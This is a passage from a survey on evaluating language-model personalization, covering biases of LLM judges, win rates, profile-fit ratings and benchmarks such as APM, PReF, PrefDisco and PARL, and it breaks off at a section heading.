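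A personalized response may also have gone through more drafting and revision than the baseline's. A method that writes a draft, revises it for the user and picks the best of several revisions should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of drafts and revisions. A wrong-user control handles this well. The judge, who must be Ana or know her, chooses between a response personalized for her and one that the same method personalized for Ben. The method's training and editing are the same for both responses, so they give neither an advantage. As with accuracy, the method must also beat a population-tuned model.

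### Judges that prefer long or formatted answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the biases of five language model judges on pairs of responses with essentially the same content. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of response minus the share for the other. If ties count as half wins, a bias score b gives a win rate of (1 + b) / 2. The table converts the published scores into the win rates a model would get just by adding markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, or by writing answers almost three times as long.

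| Judge | Win rate from markdown | Win rate from extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 48% |

A personalization method that produces more bullet points could thus have a win rate above 80% with three of these judges, even if it used no information about the user. Human readers seem to have a weaker preference for formatting. Two people who judged 30 of the markdown pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The length results come from only 50 pairs, so the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could easily be chance deviations from 50%. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

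Length may matter less than the appearance of substance. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers, but marked answers down for obvious padding. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won only 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons, but those responses also differed in quality, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of length.

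### Judges that prefer the first or second response

Position bias can inflate or shrink a win rate, depending on how the responses are ordered. Suppose a judge picks the second response regardless of content on 30% of pairs, and prefers the personalized response on 64% of the rest. The personalized response's win rate is then about 75% if it always comes second, and about 60% if the order is random. Randomizing the order therefore prevents position bias from creating a gain, but the verdicts based on position still pull the win rate towards 50% when the gain is real.

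Recent measurements of position bias disagree. Soumik found bias scores of at most 0.04 and considers the problem negligible in current models. That test used two identical responses and allowed ties, so a tie was the obvious verdict. Position may have more influence when responses differ and the choice is close. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries for which the judge's verdict changed with their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It picked the second summary in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker tendency to choose the second summary.

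Position bias can change direction even for a single judge. GPT-4o-mini strongly favored the second response in the tests by *BayesJudge* and by Xu and colleagues, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Subtracting a fixed amount for position would be unsafe, since the right amount seems to depend on the task and the instructions.

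### What corrections can and cannot do

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) provides some support for this rule. On questions with a known correct answer, four judges were right on 60 to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, and on 47 to 51% of the pairs where it changed, which is about chance.

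Soumik also tested how much such corrections improve agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs. Judging in both orders raised agreement by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 7.5 points for Gemini, to 71%, and by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of this improvement may come from the models calling more ties, because a tie counted as correct when the human verdict was also a tie.

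Length and style are harder to correct for. A common approach is to add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimate it from the verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that verdicts alone cannot determine this term. Suppose elaborate answers beat plain ones as often as answers one point better would. They may really be one point better, or both kinds may be equally good and the judge may add a point for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every size of bias fitted the data equally well.

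A correction must therefore rely on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. This is especially risky for personalization, because if Ana wants more detail, the correction will remove some of her real gain as if it were judge bias.

Xu and colleagues describe two ways to address the problem. The first measures how much the judge favors elaboration itself by having it compare a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. The second uses ten or more trusted human labels to check whether the correction improves the ranking. Position bias does not pose this problem, because the researcher can swap the order of the responses without changing either one.

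Their results also suggest that better judges need less correction. They asked 15 judges to find the five best of 30 answers. Correcting for elaboration raised the share of the best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points for five of the cheaper judges, but made no difference for the strongest ones. This is compatible with the strong markdown preferences that Soumik found in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, because the answers in the ranking test contained different numbers of false statements, so a capable judge could rank them by accuracy rather than style. Two personalized responses to an everyday question may both be correct, which leaves more room for the judge's style preferences to affect the result.

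### The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark

*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) presents the Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark, which is designed so that a judge's tastes cancel out. Its simulated users have writing traits, such as enthusiastic, anxious or tech-savvy, and a random mapping links these traits to preferred response styles, such as persuasive, casual or gentle. Enthusiastic writers may want persuasive answers in one run and answers that are not gentle in the next.

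A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in each user's manner, and the rewritten prompts form that user's history. The personalization method receives the history but not the user's traits or the mapping from traits to preferences. During training, it can submit responses to simulated users and receive their scores, so it can learn, for example, what enthusiastic writers want in this run. It must then infer the trait from a new user's history and write responses that fit that user's preferences.

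For each response y, a judge rates how strongly the response shows each style j, on a scale from 1 to 10. Call this rating J_j(y). The judge receives no information about the user. If a_i is +1 when the user has trait i, −1 for the opposite trait and 0 otherwise, and C_ji is the mapping's link from trait i to style j, then

reward = sum over all i and j of C_ji × a_i × J_j(y).

In the standard version, each user has one active trait, and each trait is linked to one style. The reward is the rating for that style, negated if the user dislikes it.

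The benchmark's main guarantee is that a model that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero. Suppose an enthusiastic user gets a response that the judge rates 8 for persuasiveness, the linked style. The mapping was equally likely to make this user like or dislike persuasiveness, so the expected reward is

½ × 8 + ½ × (−8) = 0.

If the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives a 10, the result is still zero. The general proof applies the same step to each term in the sum. Because the mapping is independent of the user, the prompt and the response, the average of C_ji × a_i × J_j(y) equals the average of C_ji times the average of a_i × J_j(y). The average of C_ji is zero by design, so each term averages to zero, and so does the sum.

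The argument for the win rate is similar. Suppose two responses that both ignore the user get ratings of 8 and 5 for the linked style. The first wins by 3 if the user likes the style and loses by 3 if the user dislikes it, and these cases are equally likely. If the ratings are the same, the responses tie under either sign. Wins and losses therefore have equal probability, namely

P(win) = P(loss) = ½ × (1 − P(tie)).

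The expected win rate is exactly 50% if ties count as half a win, and lower if they count as zero. The general version of this result requires that a user's whole set of likes and dislikes be as probable as its exact reverse, which random signs ensure.

Both proofs hold whenever the responses do not depend on the mapping. A model that reads the user's history but has had no feedback under this mapping therefore also has an expected reward of zero, because it has no information about which styles go with the traits. It can't gain reward on average by relying on stereotypes, such as assuming that anxious people want gentle answers, or by writing as though it knew the user, which can fool judges who rate personalization as a whole.

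### Results on the benchmark

Spohn and colleagues tested several methods with 4,000 training users, 1,000 test users and ten random mappings. Retrieval finds the three training users whose histories are most similar to the new user's, then puts examples or a summary of their preferences into the prompt. Routing trains a small classifier to predict the user's strongest style preference from their history, then gives the language model an instruction such as "be persuasive". The oracle skips the prediction and uses the correct style. The table compares Qwen-3.5-27B's responses under these methods with its own non-personalized responses.

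| Method | Win-loss ratio | Share of decided comparisons | Average reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personalized control | 1.04 | 51% | +0.02 |
| Retrieval, with summaries | 1.16 | 54% | +0.26 |
| Retrieval, with examples | 1.17 | 54% | +0.22 |
| Routing | 1.79 | 64% | +1.11 |
| Oracle | 2.88 | 74% | +1.93 |

The control's ratio of 1.04 is close to 1, as the proof predicts, and the difference is within the range of chance, since the standard deviation across the ten mappings was 0.08. Routing's ratio is far higher. Its responses moved an average of 1.1 points on the ten-point scale in the direction the user preferred, and the oracle's moved 1.9 points. Even the oracle lost about a quarter of decided comparisons. Short factual questions leave little room for style, and the ordinary response sometimes suits the user by chance.

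Routing's ratio also rose with the number of earlier prompts per user, as it should if the personalization is real, from 1.52 with one prompt to 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four. With the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B, routing reached 1.40, while retrieval was no better than the baseline.

Spohn and colleagues tried four ways of labeling the training users, and the best one reached a ratio of 1.90. Their headline ratio of 1.79 comes from the default method, which avoids most of the bias from picking the best setting. As a side effect, routing lowered the model's accuracy by 4.5 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 10.5 points on a test of truthfulness and 14.1 points on a test of age bias.

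The preferences in this design are artificial. A good score shows that a method can learn arbitrary links between how people write and what they like, but nobody knows how strong such links are in real people. If anxious people do tend to want gentle answers, a real product should use that fact, but doing so does not raise the benchmark score. The traits are also unusually easy to detect. The phrase "nervous about" was more than 6,000 times as common in the prompts of anxious users as in other prompts.

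The guarantee also covers only the zero point. Because gpt-oss-120b provides both the training scores and the final ratings, a method could learn what this judge rates as persuasive even if readers would disagree. The random signs cancel the judge's general bias toward a style but do not make its ratings of that style accurate.

### PReF's 67% win rate

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF and tested it with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs in technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned the volunteer's preferences from the first 15 choices, and the last 15 were used to measure its win rate against GPT-4o's default responses. The personalized response won 67% of the time, and pairs where the volunteer preferred neither response counted as ties.

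The reported 95% interval is 57.4 to 76.6%, about twice as wide as the 63 to 71% expected if all 420 test comparisons had been independent. The wider interval corresponds to only about 92 independent comparisons, as one would expect if verdicts cluster strongly by person. Some volunteers preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The interval still excludes 50%, so these volunteers probably preferred the personalized responses on average.

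It is less certain that the volunteers preferred these responses because they were personalized. GPT-4o produced them by revising the baseline response, which kept the subject matter similar, and PReF then picked from a large pool of revisions in different styles. The instructions asked for a single short paragraph in both cases, which limits any advantage from length. But the baseline responses were neither revised nor selected, and those steps might have improved the responses for any reader. The volunteers were also alike in age and education, so one style might have suited most of them. Showing each volunteer some revisions selected for another volunteer would have tested both explanations.

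Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a larger test on their simulated version of PRISM, with a language model as the judge. PReF beat the non-personalized model 76.7% of the time with five answers from each new user and 80.2% with ten. Its win rate was only about 10 points higher than that of a pooled reward model in the same test. The pooled model must therefore have won around 70% of the time, so about two-thirds of the gain over the original model required no information about the individual user.

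### Win rates for different personas

A win rate also depends on whose preferences the judge applies. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try out models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. They automated the process for 100 programming problems and four invented users, or personas, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Three language models judged each pair of answers in both orders from the persona's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won automatically.

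The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in the study, with the share of ties in brackets. These win rates compare two different models, so they are not personalization gains. The personalized prompts are rewritten to fit the persona, and the control prompts are neutral paraphrases.

| Persona | Original prompt | Personalized prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% (0%) | 94% (1%) | 8% (1%) |
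| Intermediate | 16% (2%) | 77% (2%) | 19% (3%) |
| Researcher | 63% (2%) | 97% (0%) | 70% (2%) |
| Advanced | 88% (0%) | 82% (2%) | 95% (1%) |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. Its average over the four personas was 44%, which does not represent any of them well.

The change for the beginner, from 9% to 94%, shows how much a model's default style can matter. Itzhak and colleagues observed that GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers that focus on the solution, but the judges preferred its answers once the prompt asked for what a beginner wants. Any user may likewise be able to get some of a personalized model's advantage over an unadapted baseline by stating a preference in the prompt, so it is useful to also compare the personalized model with a baseline that receives such a request.

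The way ties are counted can change these win rates greatly. When Itzhak and colleagues counted every pair in which both programs worked as a tie, the 94% win rate fell to 15%, with 84% ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives about 57%. Both rules are reasonable, but the original rule measures which answer the beginner would like better, while the tie rule mostly measures which program works.

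Win rates also depend on the choice of judges, especially when a judge is one of the models being compared. GPT-5.1 won 58% of the time against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on personalized prompts for the advanced developer, but both models were among the three judges. Without their votes, GPT-5.1's win rate was 40%, although that figure depends on a single judge, Qwen3-14B.

A study can easily overcount its evidence if it treats several judges' verdicts on the same two answers as independent tests of which model suits the user. In the same comparison, GPT-5.1 won 55% of the time for the intermediate persona, whether the three judges' verdicts were counted separately or reduced by majority vote to one per pair. The result was statistically significant only when they were counted separately.

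## Language-model ratings of fit to a stated profile

To rate profile fit, a language model scores each response separately against a written description of the user. The gain is the average rating of the personalized responses minus that of the baseline's responses to the same prompts. Users do not have to choose between responses, but the scoring model can give high ratings to text that only sounds personal or that fits an inaccurate profile.

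### One score or several

The judge receives a profile, a prompt, a response and a scale. Suppose the profile reads "Ben is new to cooking. He wants short answers, exact amounts and the reason for each step", and Ben asks how to stop pasta from sticking together. Response A is:

"A big pot with plenty of water helps, because it dilutes the starch that makes pasta sticky. Stirring helps most early on, when the surface is stickiest. It's better to skip the oil, because it keeps the sauce from clinging. You'll do great!"

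Response B is:

"Boil 500 g of pasta in 5 liters of water. Stir for the first 2 minutes."

A holistic judge returns one number for each response, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. It might give both a 4 out of 5, A for being helpful and friendly and B for being short. Nobody could tell from these numbers how much the profile affected them. A judge that scores each criterion separately might return:

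| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 5 |
| Exact amounts | 1 | 5 |
| Reasons for each step | 5 | 1 |

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, combine such ratings into a weighted average,

profile fit = sum over criteria j of w_j × g_j,

where g_j is the rating on criterion j and the weights w_j add up to 1. If Ben's weights are 0.5 for brevity, 0.3 for amounts and 0.2 for reasons, A scores 2.3 and B scores 4.2. If he cares mostly about reasons, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, A wins by 3.6 to 2.6. Holistic judges also weigh the criteria against each other, but nobody can see or check the weights. Neither method checks whether the cooking advice is correct, so that needs a score of its own.

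### Responses that only sound personal

Spohn and colleagues, who built the random-mapping benchmark, also tested how easily a judge mistakes style for personalization. They generated responses to 100 prompts in four configurations, none of which included user information. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each response for general quality and for personalization from 1 to 10. It rated personalization once without a profile, once with a random set of traits and once with a fictional persona.

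| Configuration | No profile | Random traits | Persona | Quality | Sign-balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no instructions | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 | 8.06 | 5.52 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no instructions | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 | 4.98 | 5.40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to write as if it knew the user well | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 6.46 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to be warm | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 7.62 | 5.48 |

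Telling the larger model to write as if it knew the user raised its personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no profile, although its rated quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. Without a profile to check the response against, the judge could only rate whether the text sounded personal. The score rose less when the judge had a profile, from 4.87 to 5.48 with random traits and from 0.81 to 1.78 with a persona. A study that compared the instructed model with the original would report a personalization gain even though the model had no user to adapt to.

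The persona scores are hard to interpret because they include an average below 1, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge may have used zeros, or the scale may have been different from the one described. The scores with random traits do not have this problem, and in them other factors besides pretending to know the user also inflated the rating. A warm tone raised the score slightly more than pretending did, and the larger model scored 1.46 points higher than the smaller one with no special instructions. Researchers could therefore add a baseline in which the model is told to pretend it knows the user. This takes one sentence in the prompt, and unless a method scores higher than the baseline, there is no evidence that its user data helps.

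The sign-balanced score hardly changed because, like the benchmark's reward, it cancels the judge's tastes with random signs. The judge rated each response on the benchmark's ten style criteria. For each prompt and criterion, a virtual coin flip decided whether to keep the rating s or replace it with 11 − s. The expected result is

½ × s + ½ × (11 − s) = 5.5,

whatever the judge's rating was. Each average covers 1,000 ratings, and if these typically lie 2.5 points from the midpoint, the average has a standard error of about 0.08. The observed scores of 5.40 to 5.52 are therefore what chance would produce.

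However, this experiment does not show that the score can detect real personalization. The coin flips were unrelated to any user, so even a response that suited someone perfectly would have an expected score of 5.5. A method can score higher by learning users' preferences only in the full benchmark, where the signs represent those preferences.

### When the generator and the judge read the same profile

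Many personalization methods put the user's profile in the prompt. If the judge reads the same profile, a high rating mainly shows that the model followed written instructions. This evaluation is circular even when the generator and the judge are different models.

In *Persona-judge*, for example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) steer models to be creative, touching and vivid, then have a GPT model judge the responses on each quality. With Gemma-2-9b-it, the steered responses won an average of 87% of comparisons on P-SOUPS prompts against responses from a model given the same instructions in its prompt. This is a reasonable test of steering, because both sides had the same instructions. But the preferences did not come from any particular person, so the win rate is not evidence that a user would be happier with the result.

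With real users, a shared profile hides mistakes in the profile itself. Suppose a language model writes profiles from people's chat histories, and 30% of the preferences it lists are the opposite of what the users want. Following a correct preference makes a response two points better for the user, and following a wrong one makes it two points worse. A judge that reads the same profiles measures a gain of 2, but the users' average gain is

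0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

Testing more users would not remove the difference, so this is inflation rather than noise.

A profile can also be true but incomplete. If Ben's profile omits his peanut allergy, a judge will give full marks to a short recipe for peanut noodles with exact amounts and reasons. Or the profile can be irrelevant to the question. When Ben asks how to comfort a grieving friend, a judge that still checks for exact amounts will mark down a good answer.

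The wrong-user control does not reveal these problems, because a response written from Ben's profile will score lower against Ana's profile even if both profiles are false. It would help to give the judge evidence that the generator has not seen, such as a profile based on the other half of Ben's history. If the first profile wrongly included a love of humor because of one joke, the second probably would not. But two profiles written by the same language model could still contain the same stereotype about beginner cooks, so the best check is to ask Ben to correct the judge's profile.

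### Rubrics built from a profile

*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) builds a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response, for each user and question. (It is unrelated to PReF, the reward-model method.) A language model first lists what any good answer to the question needs, such as accuracy and completeness. It then reads the user's preferences, reorders the list, adds anything missing, and scores the response against the result. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the general list had about ten items per question, and the model added fewer than one on average. About a quarter of the additions were things to avoid, which would have no place in a general list.

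Fu and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from PrefEval, a benchmark where the user's preference rules out some otherwise good answers. For instance, one user dislikes fish and asks for a Japanese dish. The judge scored four prepared answers, only one of which was marked as satisfactory, and gave that answer the highest score 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. For the three models with published comparisons, simply reminding the model to consider the preference gave 84 to 91%, but those figures come from the original PrefEval study and may not cover the same 200 questions.

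It is unclear how much the personalized rubric contributed. When the judge used only the general list, accuracy fell for three of the four models but stayed at about 97% for Llama 3 70B, the strongest Llama model. The scoring step normally reads the user's preference as well as the rubric. If it still read the preference in this test, Llama 3 70B did not need the personalized rubric. If it read only the general list, the model could find the right answers without knowing the user, and the questions would be a poor test of personalization. Scoring the answers with another user's preference would help show which explanation is correct.

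Choosing among four prepared answers is easier than rating how well an open-ended response suits someone. The same language model wrote and applied the rubric, so a misreading of the preference could affect both steps. The method also takes the preference as given, so it cannot correct a false profile.

In its main test, PrefDisco does not give the generator the profile that the judge uses. Li and colleagues created 100 personas and paired them with problems from ten reasoning benchmarks. For each pair, language models chose the relevant attributes, the persona's preference on each and the weights. The same persona can therefore want technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain words in an emergency. Choosing attributes for each pair reduces the problem of irrelevant criteria, although three human annotators agreed only moderately on which attributes were relevant (a kappa of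 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The benchmark compares three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model sees only the problem. In the oracle condition, it also receives the full profile that the judge uses, so the score measures how well it follows the profile. In the discovery condition, it has up to five turns to question a simulated user, who answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The main result is

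normalized fit = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline).

If the baseline scores 3.0, the oracle 4.0 and discovery 3.2, the normalized fit is 20. Normalized fit was negative for 61 of the 210 model-task combinations (29%), meaning the model's responses suited the persona better when it asked nothing. But in 38 of those 61, the loss was less than a tenth of the difference between the baseline and oracle scores. Some of these small losses could be noise, especially if that difference was small, because dividing by a small number magnifies random error.

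Li and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the answers, which fell from 65.2% in the baseline condition to 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% with discovery. Ratings of profile fit alone would not have shown this drop.

The simulated users' profiles are true and complete by definition, so the benchmark does not test what happens when a real profile is wrong. None of the three conditions gives the model another persona's profile, so some of the oracle's advantage might come from detailed instructions that would improve the answer for most people.

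### Comparing a response with the user's own writing

Another way to avoid a shared profile is to compare the response with something the user wrote. *ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) does this for tasks such as product reviews. A language model splits the generated review and the user's real one into separate points, matches the points, and decides whether each matched pair agrees in content and in style. In the version that worked best, a pair that agrees in only one of the two gets half credit.

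Suppose the user's review makes four points, the generated one makes five, and three of them match. One match agrees in both content and style, and the other two agree only in content, for a total of 2. Recall is 2/4 = 0.50, precision is 2/5 = 0.40, and the final score is their harmonic mean, 0.44. A generated review therefore scores lower if it leaves out the user's points or adds others.

Salemi and colleagues developed ExPerT partly because simpler judges were easy to manipulate. With Gemma 2 27B as the judge, adding a sentence that said the answer was certainly right raised the answer's score by 12.9% on average. When the same model compared two responses directly, swapping their order changed the result in 88% of cases. ExPerT agreed with the majority of human annotators on 74 of 100 selected pairs, compared with 69 for the best alternatives, a difference that could be due to chance.

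They also replaced a growing share of users' profiles with those of other users before generating the text. The average ExPerT score fell in a straight line, which they take as evidence that it is sensitive to personalization. But the straight line itself is not informative. If a random share p of users has the wrong profile, the expected average is

(1 − p) × score with own profile + p × score with another user's profile,

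which is linear in p for any metric. The useful result is that scores were lower with other people's profiles. Even that difference may partly reflect subject matter, because a person's past reviews often cover similar products.

Like word overlap, ExPerT rewards imitation. It also needs a text written by the user for every test prompt, which chatbot users rarely provide. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with PARL, a method that learns a rubric from a user's past writing and can then score responses to new prompts.

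PARL has a language model write yes-or-no criteria that describe the user's past texts. It discards criteria that too few of those texts satisfy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for criteria that give the user's latest text a higher score than imitations by personalized models. The table shows the share of texts that met every criterion, for one of PARL's two main versions.

| Task | User's own text | Best imitation | Non-personalized model |
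|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The user's own text outscored the best imitation by only 1.8 to 7.8 points, and by 0.3 to 5.4 points with the other version. Either the imitations were very good or the rubrics did not capture what they lacked. The gap between the user's text and the non-personalized model's was much larger, but this does not by itself show that the rubrics capture individual taste, because PARL learned to separate each user's writing from machine-written text, not from other people's writing. Most human reviews could meet a criterion such as "uses no headings and sounds unpolished", while most machine-written ones could fail it. Scoring Ben's reviews with Ana's rubric would show how much of the gap is specific to Ana.

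PARL's comparisons also show that splitting a judgment into criteria is not enough by itself to reliably tell a user's own text from imitations. A holistic judge given the same histories scored some generic Reddit posts above the user's own and hardly distinguished between headlines. When the same large language model wrote criteria without PARL's training, the user's own text scored less than one point above the best imitation on reviews and posts, and 2.2 points below it on headlines.

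Training can also produce criteria that are useless because almost any text meets them. Qiu and colleagues tried a version that received a reward only when the user's own text did well. On Amazon reviews, at least 99.8% of texts from every source, including the non-personalized model, met its criteria. *P-Check*, a similar method, avoids this by giving more weight to criteria that help distinguish preferred responses (*P-Check*, 2026).

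PARL still depends on a long history and assumes that the user's tastes do not change. Its pass rates are also hard to compare between users, because a text must meet every criterion and longer rubrics are therefore harder to pass. If a text has an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, it passes a rubric of two criteria about 90% of the time and a rubric of ten about 60%.

### How consistent the ratings are

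Like pairwise verdicts, a judge's ratings can change from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbot answers, and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3, which gave the same judgment all three times in only 61% of cases. The judges were also much less consistent on some criteria than on others. All of them were unreliable on fluency when rating summaries, for example, so researchers should check consistency separately for each criterion in a rubric.

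Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If a single rating has reliability r, meaning the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between responses, the average of k ratings has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability was 0.75 for one run and 0.94 for the average of five, as the formula predicts. Even after averaging, the scores can still be too noisy to detect smaller differences. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran its judge ten times on 200 responses per task. The remaining uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

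Rating more prompts is often a better use of computation than rerunning the judge on the same prompts. Suppose the difference between the ratings of a personalized and a baseline response has a variance of 2.25, of which 1.0 comes from the judge's randomness and the rest from differences between prompts and users. Detecting an average gain of 0.3 points with 80% probability then takes about 196 prompts with one run each. Using five runs per prompt reduces this to about 126 prompts but requires more than three times as many ratings.

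A language-model judge can give consistent ratings and still be inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the sampling temperature caused 38 to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a judge look reliable without making it more accurate. Each judge's average severity barely changed with temperature, and the judges erred in different directions. Repeating a rating therefore only made a biased estimate more precise.

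If the same judge rates both responses, a constant difference in severity between judges does not affect the measured gain. Suppose one judge gives the personalized response 8 and the baseline 7, while a stricter judge gives them 6 and 5. Both measure a gain of 1. But if the first judge rates only the personalized response and the stricter judge rates only the baseline, the gain appears to be 3. If they swap responses, it appears to be −1. Using the same judge does not remove a bias toward one response's style, such as the preference for warmth in the fake-personalization experiment.

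A judge's ratings can also conflict with its own pairwise comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores on a five-point scale disagreed with its pairwise verdicts in 23% of cases, including cases where it gave two responses equal scores but preferred one. A profile-fit gain and a win rate from the same judge can therefore lead to different conclusions.

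A coarse scale causes part of the problem by hiding small differences. If a judge gives one response a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and another a 90% probability of a 4 and 10% of a 3, the most likely score for both is 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.9. Wang and colleagues reduced the conflicts to 15% by calculating expected scores on a finer scale and using a better method to resolve ties in the comparisons.

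Users can want opposite things, so profile-fit judges should also be checked for whether they rate opposite preferences consistently. Spohn and colleagues asked candidate judges to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a response followed a style and, separately, how well it avoided that style. The two ratings should add up to about 11 and be negatively correlated across responses. They chose gpt-oss-120b partly because it did well on both tests.

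Suppose a judge rates a response on a scale from 1 to 10, giving it 7 for being persuasive and 6 for avoiding persuasion. Consistent ratings would add up to 11, but these add up to 13, so the response seems to suit both a user who likes persuasion and one who dislikes it. Reversing the second rating gives 11 − 6 = 5, and averaging this with the 7 gives 6 for persuasiveness. This removes the effect of a general tendency to agree with whatever the question asks, but a judge that misunderstands persuasiveness could still give consistent ratings that are wrong under both wordings.

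## Whether people agree with the automatic ratings

Researchers can validate a model judge only by comparing its ratings with people's, and the result depends on which people they ask. The user who receives a response can say whether it suits them (a first-person judgment), or a stranger can read the user's profile and guess (a third-person judgment). A panel can also rate responses by its members' own tastes, but that measures general appeal rather than fit to the user.

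A profile can mislead a stranger who knows nothing else about the user, just as it can mislead a model judge. If Ana's profile says she likes short answers, but she wants every detail about the side effects of her mother's medicine, the stranger and the judge would probably agree with each other and both be wrong. The user's own verdict is the best standard available, although people often reverse their choices when they see the same pair of responses again, and they can like a response that does not help them.

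### How well judges and strangers predict a user's choice

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) reports an early test of model judges against people's own answers. Each judge read a profile of mostly demographic facts, such as age, education and religion, then predicted which of two options the person had chosen or written. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

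| Dataset | What GPT-4 had to identify | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The chatbot answer the person rated higher | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | The essay the person wrote about a news article | 49.8% | 59.1% |
| Personal Reddit | The online post the person wrote | – | 94.6% |

The paper attributes the comparison without a profile to another model, but the figures with a profile are identical to GPT-4's main results, so both columns are probably GPT-4's. Personal Reddit is a weak test of taste because its posts contain clues to the author's age, job or location. On PRISM, the only one of the four datasets with chatbot answers, GPT-4 kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing without the profile. Newer models may infer more from the same facts, but a person's age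 and religion reveal little about whether they like bullet points.

Crowdworkers were about as accurate as GPT-4 at guessing a person's answers from their profile. On 300 of the OpinionQA questions, the majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, a difference of three questions. Individual crowdworkers were right 59.6% of the time. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model judge is comparable to a third-person human judge. That is true here, but the majority vote and GPT-4 were each wrong on more than a third of the questions, which had only two options.

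Errors at this rate would hide most of a real gain, as flipped choices do in an accuracy test. If users preferred the personalized response 70% of the time, and a judge identified their preference correctly 62% of the time whichever response they preferred, the measured win rate would be about 55%. If the judge is also biased towards personalized responses, the measured win rate could instead be too high.

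Dong and colleagues tried to remove unreliable verdicts by having each judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100, with 80 as the threshold for high certainty. GPT-4 was right on 91% of the high-certainty pairs and 70% of the others on PRISM, and on 80% and 60% on OpinionQA. The method discards most of the data, since only 12% of the PRISM pairs and 16% of the OpinionQA questions passed the threshold. It also needs a capable judge, because GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when its stated certainty was high.

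On PRISM, GPT-4's certainty seems to have depended little on information about the user. Given only the person's religion, it still produced high-certainty verdicts on 92 pairs, compared with 120 for the full profile, and it was right on 88% of those 92. Dong and colleagues attribute this to large differences in quality between the two answers in a pair. A researcher who kept only the high-certainty verdicts would therefore be selecting pairs on which most users agree, which leave little room for personalization. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's certainty did depend on the profile. Reducing the profile to religion cut the number of high-certainty verdicts from 480 to 10.

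### Which traits people consider relevant

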